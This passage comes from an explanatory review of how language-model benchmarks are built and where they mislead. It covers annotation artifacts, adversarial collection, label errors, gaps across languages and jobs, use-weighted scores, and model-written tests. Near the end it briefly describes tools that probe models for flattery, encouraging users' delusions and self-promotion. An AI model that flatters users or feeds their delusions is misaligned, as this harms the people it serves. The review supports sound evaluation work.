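The workers' wording had revealed the answers. Words such as "nobody" and "no" were common in the false sentences. For true sentences, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for uncertain ones they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention. SNLI's instructions had included examples of some of these patterns. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and one about puppies running to catch a stick as an uncertain one. Gururangan and colleagues also tested stronger models that were given the captions. The best scored about 86% on the whole test but only about 73% on the items that the simple classifier had misclassified, so the revealing wording had raised the overall score.

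A dataset with hundreds of thousands of items may also come from few people. Fewer than 400 workers wrote the roughly 430,000 items in MultiNLI, an average of more than 1,000 each. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets in which a few workers had written most of the items. Models became more accurate when they were given a code for the worker who wrote each item, and they could identify the most productive workers from their writing. They often did worse on items by workers who had written none of the training data. A test written by the same workers as the training data therefore overstates how well a model will do on other people's questions.

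In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) traced part of the problem to the people who design the datasets. They examined 14 datasets and found that the examples in the instructions often followed a few patterns, which workers then repeated in the items they wrote. Models scored worse on items that departed from those patterns. Hiring more workers wouldn't solve this, because they would all read the same instructions.

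These three studies measured repetition, not whether workers prefer common content. A worker could use a single pattern to write 1,000 sentences about 1,000 obscure villages. Repetition does make a preference for common content more plausible, since a familiar topic is also quicker to write about, and "animal" is a broader word than "dog". But a direct test would need to compare the topics workers choose with the topics people bring up when they use a model.

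Godbole and Jia state that standard annotation procedures over-sample the head, but they cite other work for this and did not measure it when they re-sorted datasets by likelihood. Two of their examples are question-answering datasets whose creators restricted them to popular web pages or to frequent search queries. Those restrictions favour common content, but they are choices of source material and are unrelated to workers' memory or pay. Similarly, SNLI's captions describe photographs from Flickr, so most of its items would have been about everyday scenes whoever wrote them.

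### Writing items until a model fails

Adversarial collection gives workers a reason to avoid the easy patterns. Instead of accepting any valid item, it has people write items until a particular model gets them wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build *Adversarial NLI*, a dataset for the same task as SNLI:

1. A worker receives a passage and a target answer, for example "must be false", and writes a sentence to match.
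2. The model reads both and answers immediately.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to a set number of attempts.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check that the worker's answer is correct before the item can enter the test set.
5. After collecting enough items, the researchers train a stronger model, partly on the new items, and start another round against it.

The first round targeted BERT, an early Google language model, and the next two targeted versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind. The workers' task became harder, with about 18% of their attempts fooling the model and passing the check in the first round and about 8% in the second. Even after training on items from all three rounds, RoBERTa got 74%, 49% and 44% right on the three test sets, where guessing would have scored 33%. It scored 93% on SNLI, the ordinary test, which gave little indication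 that people could find so many failures within a few attempts.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) put the loop on a public website. It began with four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection, and let researchers replace the target model whenever a better one became available. The idea was that a test that keeps changing cannot become obsolete the way fixed tests do once models score near the maximum.

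Critics object that the items depend too much on the model people were trying to fool. A model necessarily scores zero on items that people kept because it got them wrong, while another model with just as many weaknesses elsewhere may do well. This makes the scores on *Adversarial NLI* harder to interpret. RoBERTa did worst in the two rounds that targeted it, but those later rounds may also have been harder.

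*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mainly studied a related method, which starts with an existing test and removes the items that are easy for a chosen model. The researchers repeated the filtering with 18 different models. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models changed depending on which model was used as the filter. The filtered tests also had an unusually large share of items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most disputable answers. Smaller experiments on *Adversarial NLI* and another adversarially collected dataset gave similar results, with the target model's score falling most.

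Godbole and Jia found no such penalty when they selected test items by likelihood instead. GPT-2 trailed T5 by 9.3 percentage points on a random split and by 8.8 points on a split created using GPT-2.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial collection leaves out whatever the target model already does well, even if those abilities are essential to the task. A later model could lose one of them without its score falling. Such a test concentrates on a few weaknesses, and making it longer would mostly add items about the same ones.

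Supporters can reply that adversarial collection is meant to find weaknesses rather than to measure how often they matter. Kiela and colleagues concede that the method risks producing unnatural data. But it has an advantage over random sampling for finding rare failures, because a person who suspects where a weakness lies may need only a few attempts to trigger it. This defense works as long as nobody reads the resulting score as a failure rate, since an 8% success rate among workers trying to fool a model is little evidence of how often the model fails for ordinary users.

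Benchmark prompts can differ greatly from what people ordinarily ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a chatbot log. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. Tests of harmful requests ought to differ from ordinary traffic, so this difference is not in itself a fault. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more useful, but the researchers know of no large public collection of them.

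### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some of a model's apparent failures are errors in the test's official answers, or labels. Suppose 20 labels in a test of 1,000 items are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and one that fails only on two correctly labeled items scores 97.8%. A developer who knows about the bad labels may reasonably attribute the whole shortfall to them and stop looking, although the second model would fail 2,000 times in a million uses.

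Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that this was happening with popular benchmarks. They corrected or removed mislabelled or ambiguous questions in fifteen of them. The best models of the time still failed on some simple questions, including school arithmetic, and some failures followed patterns that nobody had reported before. For instance, when asked which of two events happened second, some models repeatedly named the first.

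Kim and colleagues cite this work for the finding that OpenAI's o1 model still failed on around 0.1% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, after the corrections. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so 0.1% is about one question. One failure in that many questions is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.4%. Correcting the labels makes real failures visible, but the test is still too small to measure their rate precisely.

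Label errors can be especially common in specialist subjects. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, report an estimated error rate of about 6.5% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but 57% for its virology questions. Virology is a single, extreme case, but fewer people can spot a mistake in a virology question than in a sum, so rare content may well have worse labels in general. If so, real failures on it are also harder to recognise, because a low score could come from the model's mistakes or from errors in the answer key.

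Newer benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also contain mistakes even after expert review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that specialists re-examined 50 tasks from BixBench, a biology benchmark, and revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. The paper's researchers also used language models to search for mistakes in ScienceAgentBench, which its creators and nine outside experts had already reviewed several times, and the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects.

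### Missing languages, jobs and everyday tasks

A benchmark can leave out most of what people need even if its labels are all correct. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 compared the content of existing benchmarks with an outside list, such as the world's languages or the occupations in an economy.

The clearest gaps in the coverage of rare content are in languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, catalogued 51 multilingual benchmarks, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They used a language model to extract the details from each benchmark's paper, then checked them by hand. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task studied. The 160 with the fewest usually have tests for one to three. Over half of the entries for this group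 concern translation or simple classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Safety tests are scarce in every language and almost nonexistent in this group.

Many languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check a surprising result against another test. The audit gives the share of such languages as 36% but their number as 48, which would be 22% of 219.

Translation adds a less visible gap in coverage. In the audit, 56% of the dataset-language combinations consist of material translated from English. A question about American history is still about American history after it is translated into Amharic. A translated test may therefore cover a rare language but still consist mostly of questions about topics that are common in English text.

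In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 61% used untranslated material. This appears to contradict the previous figure, but the two audits count different things. An English dataset translated into 50 languages counts as one paper for Wu and colleagues but as 50 combinations for Uppadhyay and colleagues. Most projects may therefore start from original text even though most tests in a typical small language are translations.

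Translated tests also seem to predict local users' opinions of a model less well than tests written in the users' language. Wu and colleagues compared benchmark scores with people's judgments of the same models. For Chinese, those judgments had a correlation of 0.68 with scores on a benchmark written in Chinese, and 0.47 and 0.49 with scores on translated ones.

Wu and colleagues' review also shows how much test authors depend on convenient material. News supplied 17% of the benchmarks and social media 13%, while health supplied 4.5% and law 3.8%. Two-thirds of the papers tested only whether a model could choose or assign a label. Yet help with writing made up 30–45% of chatbot requests in each of the six languages for which the review examined them, including English, Chinese and Russian. Writing is much harder to mark automatically than a choice between labels.

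Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, found a similar pattern in benchmarks for agents. They took 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total, drew a sample of about 10,000 tasks, and had a language model match each one to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Two people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Most tasks fell under computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields where people mostly work on computers had very few:

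| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that convenience explains this pattern too, since a program can check whether code runs but not whether a manager made a sensible decision. In their figures, a benchmark's size has little to do with how many fields of work it covers. WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, has 12,251 tasks and covers 9% of the fields, while GDPval has 220 tasks, written to resemble the work of different professions, and covers 48%.

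Employment is a questionable standard for a test of language models, because people use models more in some jobs than in others, and programmers use them a great deal. Miller and Tang used a more direct measure, a dataset in which Anthropic had sorted over four million prompts to its Claude models by occupational task. They took the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of all use, and assigned each to one or more of six broad capabilities. Technical assistance, which includes programming, was relevant to 65% of this use. Agent benchmarks are thus heavily tilted towards programming compared with employment, but perhaps much less so compared with what people ask models to do. Any claim that a benchmark is unrepresentative needs a stated reference distribution, meaning the distribution of inputs that the benchmark's results are supposed to describe.

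Miller and Tang then looked at about 20 benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release models. These covered only three of the six capabilities: technical assistance, finding information and summarising. In a wider search, they found two benchmarks for writing, but no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing somebody's work (relevant to 59% of the use they examined) or for organising data (relevant to 4%).

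The missing 59% results partly from their method. They could assign a task to several capabilities but assigned each benchmark only to the one it tests most directly. Correcting errors in existing software, for example, counted as both technical assistance and reviewing work, while SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix reported faults in real software, counted only as technical assistance. Much of the reviewing in the usage data may therefore be debugging, which benchmarks do test. The evidence for a gap is stronger for requests such as commenting on the tone of an email.

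Miller and Tang looked only at the 100 most common tasks, so everything they found missing from benchmarks is common. The writing requests in Wu and colleagues' data are also common. Benchmarks evidently leave out common tasks that are hard to grade as well as rare ones that nobody thought of. Neither audit can show which omission causes more undetected failures, because that would require failure rates on the missing tasks.

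Taking test items from real conversations fixes only some of these gaps. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) rates benchmarks on eight aspects of how a system interacts with its users. Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to two anonymous models and vote for the better one, covers four of the eight to some degree. Arena-Hard, a set of prompts selected from Chatbot Arena, covers one. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations and includes exchanges of up to five turns, but it scores only a single reply. A failure that develops over a long conversation, such as forgetting an early instruction, could be common in the source data and still never affect the score.

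### Weighting items by use

Most benchmarks report a plain average, which gives every item the same weight. Weighting each kind of item by its share of use instead gives an estimate of the error rate in use:

error rate in use = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where w is a kind's share of use and e is the model's failure rate on it. This can change which of two models looks better. Compare the earlier model, here called Model A, with a second one that is slightly worse on common queries but much better on rare ones. Rare queries again make up 10% of use, but only 1% of the test.

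| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on common queries | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate on rare queries | 20% | 8% |
| Expected error on the test (1% rare) | 1.19% | 2.06% |
| Error in use (10% rare) | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Model B makes nearly twice as many errors as Model A on the test, but fewer in use. Model B is the better choice whenever rare queries make up more than one-thirteenth (about 7.7%) of use, but the test's average doesn't show this.

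Reweighting makes the score less precise. If the test has 1,000 items, only ten are rare, and Model A will fail on about two of them. One more or one fewer failure changes its estimated failure rate on rare queries by ten percentage points and its weighted error by one point, which is over three times the real difference between the models. Test writers would do better to make rare items a much larger share of the test than they are of use, and then give each one less weight. With 500 rare and 500 common items, the standard error of Model A's weighted score falls from about 1.3 points to about 0.4. That is still too large to distinguish the two models reliably by weighted score, but their failure rates on rare queries, 20% and 8%, would be easy to tell apart.

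Some rankings are more sensitive to weights than others. *BenchScope* (2026) tested 10,000 random sets of weights on a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks and includes well over a thousand models. The top model changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed closer to equal, the top model changed in 19% of cases. So many models are in contention for first place that small changes can determine which one gets it.

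The ranking in *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment banking tasks, was much more stable. The paper tried three other ways of weighting the marking criteria and also tripled the weight of one category at a time, and no model moved by more than one place. But neither these weights, which came from judgments about what matters in banking work, nor the random ones in *BenchScope* reflect how often people make each kind of request. Somebody would have to measure that to find out whether weighting by use would reorder either ranking.

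## How language models write tests when prompted

Writing hundreds of rare test items by hand takes time and specialist knowledge, so many test authors now ask a language model to write them. A large model has read about far more villages, diseases and dishes than any person has. But it mostly writes about the common ones unless the method steers it toward rarer ones, and in the most direct experiment, asking for rarer content did not help.

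### Why repeated requests return similar items

A language model writes by sampling, which means picking each token at random according to its probability. Suppose that a model, when asked for a history question, picks Napoleon as the subject 20% of the time and a former mayor of Cochabamba one time in a million. A thousand separate requests will produce roughly 200 questions about Napoleon and almost certainly none about the mayor.

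Users can flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the chance of picking a token with probability p becomes proportional to

p^(1/T)

so unlikely tokens gain when T is above 1. The trouble is that most unlikely tokens are wrong. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the usual word has a probability of 90%, nine rarer but sensible words have 1% each, and the last 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 words that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.2, the combined share of the rarer sensible words rises from 9% to 16%, but nonsense rises from 1% to 8%. At a temperature of 2, nonsense takes 84%. If real models overrate ill-formed text, as LeBrun and colleagues found in small ones, the errors will be worse.

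Top-p sampling, a common safeguard, keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. In this example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the usual word, which removes the rare sensible words along with the nonsense.

### How later training narrows the output

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then adjust it towards replies that people rated highly (preference training). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the second stage narrows a model's output because raters prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and model a rating as

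reward = true quality + α × log-likelihood under the base model

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may reflect real quality.

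Even a modest α can have a large effect. Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good replies, the best solution to that trade-off is

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model tells one of two equally good jokes 80% of the time and the other 20%. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.285, then γ is 3, and the odds of the first joke rise from 4:1 to 64:1. The model now tells that joke 98.5% of the time.

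Supervised fine-tuning also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. On a scale where 0% means that all the poems are alike, the base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning roughly halved the score to 20.8%, and preference training roughly halved it again to 10.8%.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) also found a loss at every stage of post-training in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked versions of OLMo 2 to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured what share of the answers would have to change to match. That share was 24% for the base model, 32% after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after preference training and 44% after a last stage of reinforcement learning. A gap between base and tuned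 versions also appeared in a Mistral model whose developer describes only supervised fine-tuning. More pretraining on code did not make a Qwen model worse at the task.

Other work attributes more of the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The paper also cites a simpler explanation from Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

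A model asked to choose at random can give nearly the same answer every time. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. On some tasks, its most likely answer was more than a million times as likely as the second. Restoring a 70/30 split between the two would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

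### Similar answers from different models

A test author might use several models to try to avoid one model's habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety this adds. They collected 50 replies from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, a log of ChatGPT conversations. Their main results cover 25 models. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

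For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's replies to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The main experiment used a top-p of 0.9, which removes unlikely words. But in a second run with a higher temperature and min-p sampling, 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

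Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers overstate the problem. Any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity even if the ideas differ. In the original replies, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

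The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, one using a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies and a weaver in 13.6%, while many other ideas, such as a glacier and a calligrapher, were rarer. They tried 12 topics, and the replies about time were among the least varied.

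People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might repeat one another too. Neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. If so, a test author who pays people to write items may also get a model's usual answers.

### LINK: choosing rare content one step at a time

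*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) introduced LINK, a method that makes a model's rare knowledge easier to reach by never asking for a whole rare statement at once. It starts from a rule that a person has written with blanks for the content:

allergic_to(person X, allergen A) & type_of(ingredient Z, allergen A) & ingredient_in(ingredient Z, dish B) → cannot_eat(person X, dish B)

The rule is true whatever fills the blanks, provided that each part on the left is true. A program fills one blank at a time. Suppose it has already chosen milk as the allergen and butter as the ingredient, and now needs a dish:

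1. It prompts InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, for 50 dishes that contain butter, and repeats the request up to four times.
2. A second model, Flan-T5-XXL, acts as a critic. It judges whether each answer is a dish and whether butter is an ingredient in it. The program accepts an answer if the critic's probability for "yes" is high enough. It starts with a threshold of 0.85 and lowers it if nothing passes.
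3. A third model, LLaMA-7B, calculates the likelihood of a sentence such as "Butter is an ingredient in saag chicken." The program keeps the least likely 75% of the answers, up to a maximum of 200.

The finished item states that person X is allergic to milk and concludes that X cannot eat saag chicken. It doesn't mention the butter, so the tested model has to connect the dish to milk itself. To produce common items for comparison, the program sorts the answers in reverse order and keeps the most likely ones.

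The researchers wrote 417 rules about times, places, physical properties, and outcomes such as cures and allergies. LINK used them to produce a dataset called LINT, with about 54,000 rare statements and as many common ones. One common statement is that an organisation with a branch in the Great Lakes region has an office in North America. A rare one is that an organisation with a branch in Chile's Tarapacá region has an office in South America.

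For 200 of the rules, the researchers also asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill in all the blanks at once, then repeated the request with an added instruction to use less frequent terms. They measured the effect of this instruction as the average log-likelihood of the ordinary statements minus that of the supposedly rare ones, so a positive number means the supposedly rare statements were less likely. Online workers checked whether the content was of the right type and whether the statement was true.

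| Method | Drop in log-likelihood | Right type of content | Factually correct | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.14 | 85% | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | −0.02 | 92% | 85% | 78% |
| LINK | 0.48 | 94% | 89% | 84% |

When asked for "less frequent" statements, ChatGPT wrote ones that were slightly more likely than its ordinary statements, and GPT-4 wrote ones that were about as likely as its ordinary statements. Nine other wordings of the instruction worked no better. LINK does have an advantage in likelihood, but it may be smaller than it looks, because LINK also sorted its common statements towards high likelihood, which widens the gap between its common and uncommon statements.

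Reranking GPT-4's finished statements by likelihood and discarding a quarter of them barely helped. Discarding so few can't change the average likelihood much, and keeping a much smaller share of a longer list might have worked better. LINK filters the candidates each time it fills a blank, so an unusual ingredient leads to a new list of dishes that the model might not otherwise have mentioned. When the researchers removed this step, the likelihoods of LINK's rare and common statements overlapped completely.

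The critic mattered even more for accuracy. On a small sample of rules, 91% of LINK's rare statements were correct with the critic and 33% without it. For common statements, the figures were 93% and 60%. A model's rare statements are thus especially likely to be false, and a test author who asks for unusual items without checking them will end up with many errors in the answer key. Replacing InstructGPT with GPT-4 as the writer did not improve the finished statements.

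The critic also limits what LINK can find. If a fact is so obscure that the critic hasn't learned it, LINK may discard it as false. The researchers avoided rules about facts they thought models wouldn't have learned, such as the exact height of one tree. LINK therefore finds only less common facts that models have learned.

Algayres and colleagues used a simpler method to test rare words. They chose the words from a frequency count of the training data, then had a language model write sentences containing them. This guarantees that the words are rare without relying on a model's judgment, but it requires access to the training data.

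### How models did on LINK's statements

*In Search of the Long-Tail* then tested three models on 3,781 of the statements that people had checked. GPT-4 got 23.6% of the common ones right and 18.7% of the rare ones, a relative drop of 21%. ChatGPT fell from 2.6% to 1.3%, and Llama 2 70B from 0.6% to 0.3%. People scored 83.1% on the common statements and 82.4% on the rare ones.

The models scored so low because of how the test was marked. Each statement appeared in 13 phrasings, some with "yes" as the right answer and some with "no", and a model got credit only if it answered all 13 correctly. As with the four recall tests that Calderon and colleagues used, this rule magnifies small differences in accuracy. If the answers to the 13 phrasings were independent, 90% accuracy on each would give a score of 25% (0.9¹³), and 88% would give 19%.

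GPT-4's average over the phrasings shows a much smaller effect:

| Kind of rule | All 13 right, common → rare | Average per phrasing, common → rare | People, common → rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | 9.2% → 7.2% | 67.1% → 63.4% | 82.3% → 82.5% |
| Times | 36.9% → 28.1% | 83.1% → 79.0% | 84.7% → 83.2% |
| Outcomes and effects | 41.2% → 33.4% | 81.8% → 80.2% | 83.8% → 85.1% |
| Places | 2.9% → 3.4% | 68.9% → 67.1% | 75.7% → 67.4% |

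On the strict measure, GPT-4 did no worse on rare statements about places, but the scores rest on only about 2 right answers out of 70 and 3 out of 89, too few to show anything. On the average per phrasing, GPT-4 did worse on rare statements of all four kinds, by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The gap of about 60 points between people and GPT-4 is weak evidence of who reasons better, because people could use search engines and saw each statement in only one form. Their steady score is more useful as evidence that the rare statements weren't wrong or ambiguous more often. Some labels are still debatable. When GPT-4 was asked whether somebody aged 17 years and 8 months cannot drink bourbon, it replied that this depends on the country, which was wrong according to the official answer.

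The experiment therefore supports the claim that models from 2023 are modestly less accurate on rare content. Better evidence on newer models would require new statements, because a statement's likelihood under LLaMA-7B is a poor guide to whether it is unfamiliar to a much larger model.

### Asking newer models for unusual content

Nobody seems to have repeated LINK's comparison with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from metaphors collected by Schaeffer and colleagues, who tried five prompts asking for originality. One prompt told the model to think of what most language models would write and then do something else.

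Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the replies fell from 48% to about 35%. These figures exclude replies that the labelling model could not assign to a single idea, whose share rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas, a measure that gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. Newer models can therefore move away from the obvious answer when asked, but it's unclear whether they reach many more ideas. A test author also needs rare items to have correct answers, a requirement that doesn't apply to metaphors.

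Other recent papers still report the problem. *PRISM* (2026) reports that repeated samples from post-trained models fall into the same few kinds of answer, which makes rare but better ones harder to find. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, methods that add variety to a short list of answers start to produce repeats as the list grows. This repetition matters for a test with thousands of items.

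Newer models may have the necessary knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in their study but often failed to produce them when asked directly. A method like LINK's, which leads the model to rare content through a series of easier questions, might therefore work better with current models than it did in 2023, though this has not been tested.

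### Asking for many items at once

When items are requested separately, a model has no access to what it has already written. Asking for several items in one request lets it avoid repeating itself. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, is named after a method that also has the model state a probability for each item. A typical prompt is a request for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities.

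Verbalized Sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as separate requests did, by the embedding measure. For example, three separate requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories about a woman called Elara who vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapsed. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling and less than a quarter with separate requests.

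It is less clear that the probabilities themselves help. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, separate requests scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. Verbalized Sampling's advantage over a list was larger for poems (2.39 against 2.07) and stories (3.06 against 2.76). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on questions with many short valid answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the valid answers when asked for all of them, but 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

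A varied test doesn't necessarily include many rare items. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 name US states with probabilities, and the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large web corpus. They count this as a success because separate requests kept returning California and Texas. But web text is full of common content, so a test that follows its frequencies will contain few rare items. A test author who wants more of them can ask for items with a probability below some limit, such as 0.1. Lower limits produced more variety, though the probabilities are only the model's own estimates.

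Jang and colleagues give some reason to trust such estimates for common answers. On 100 opinion poll questions, GPT-4o came about twice as close to the real poll results when asked once for the percentages as when it answered in the role of 100 different people. Nobody has shown that it can estimate the frequency of something that occurs one time in a million.

Another remedy, called stratified sampling in statistics, is to list the attributes that items can have and request items for each combination. For instance, a test author could divide medical questions by organ, age group and country, and ask for the same number from each group. *SimpleStrat* applied stratification to questions with several valid answers and covered up to five times as many of those answers. The author or the model still has to think of the attributes, and if they miss one, the test will lack every item that depends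 on it.

More varied questions can make better training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions by each method, then trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before this training. They averaged 30.6% after training with questions from separate requests, 34.3% with questions from lists, and 37.5% with questions from the best version of Verbalized Sampling. These results don't show whether the more varied questions would also reveal more failures when used as a test.

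### Giving the model a document to start from

A test author who supplies the documents sets the topic instead of leaving it to the model. Given a local court's rules or a page about a rare disease, the model will write questions about that subject. But the model still determines what the questions cover, and it may write easy ones.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, measured this with two reading tests that people had written from Wikipedia passages. DROP asks about quantities and CondaQA about negation. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the same tests and refined their prompts over several rounds, until 89% of its questions for DROP and 73% of those for CondaQA followed the original guidelines. They removed invalid and ambiguous questions before comparing the two versions:

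| Tested model | DROP, written by people | DROP, written by GPT-4 Turbo | CondaQA, written by people | CondaQA, written by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

The scores are percentages, with partial credit on DROP. Every model scored higher on the questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, so testing a different model from the one that wrote the questions would not have removed the problem. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first. The samples were small enough that chance could explain some of that reordering.

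Another cause of the difference on DROP is that its original writers, unlike GPT-4 Turbo, had to write questions that defeated an older model. That can't explain the difference on CondaQA, where human-written questions also tended to be longer. When Gill and colleagues asked researchers which version followed the guidelines better, the researchers often chose the model's. A test author who reads a sample of such items will therefore probably approve them without noticing that they are too easy.

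Experts can help by correcting the prompts. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test about compliance with European AI law, a model wrote documents describing AI systems, some of which broke the rules. The violations were obvious and unrealistic when the prompts were short, but became much more plausible after several rounds of advice from experts, including a lawyer. Making items hard on purpose creates new risks, though. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) reports that some of its problems are awkwardly worded and that some probably have wrong or ambiguous answers, because other models did most of the checking.

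### Generating tests of behaviour

Models also write tests of how other models behave. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published 154 such test sets, on subjects including political views and flattery, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. As in the study of reading tests, this agreement shows that individual items are valid, but not that the items together cover the situations in which a behaviour occurs.

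Newer tools generate whole conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that starts from a researcher's description of one behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model reads the description and writes scenarios that might provoke the behaviour. It then simulates the user and any software the tested model tries to operate, and a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

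Bloom can reliably detect a behaviour it has been set up to test for. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd habits, such as growing more and more cheerful, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of them. The tenth habit was self-promotion, which the normal model already showed about as much as the altered one. But an elicitation rate, like a score from adversarial collection, does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Bloom also tests only for behaviours that someone has described to it.

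A diversity setting controls how much the scenarios vary. At 0.2, a set of 50 contains ten different scenarios and four variations on each. Another model rates the variety of the whole set, and its ratings rose with the setting, which confirms that the setting works. But the setting and the ratings both compare the scenarios only with one another, so 50 very different scenarios could still miss most of the situations that users bring up.

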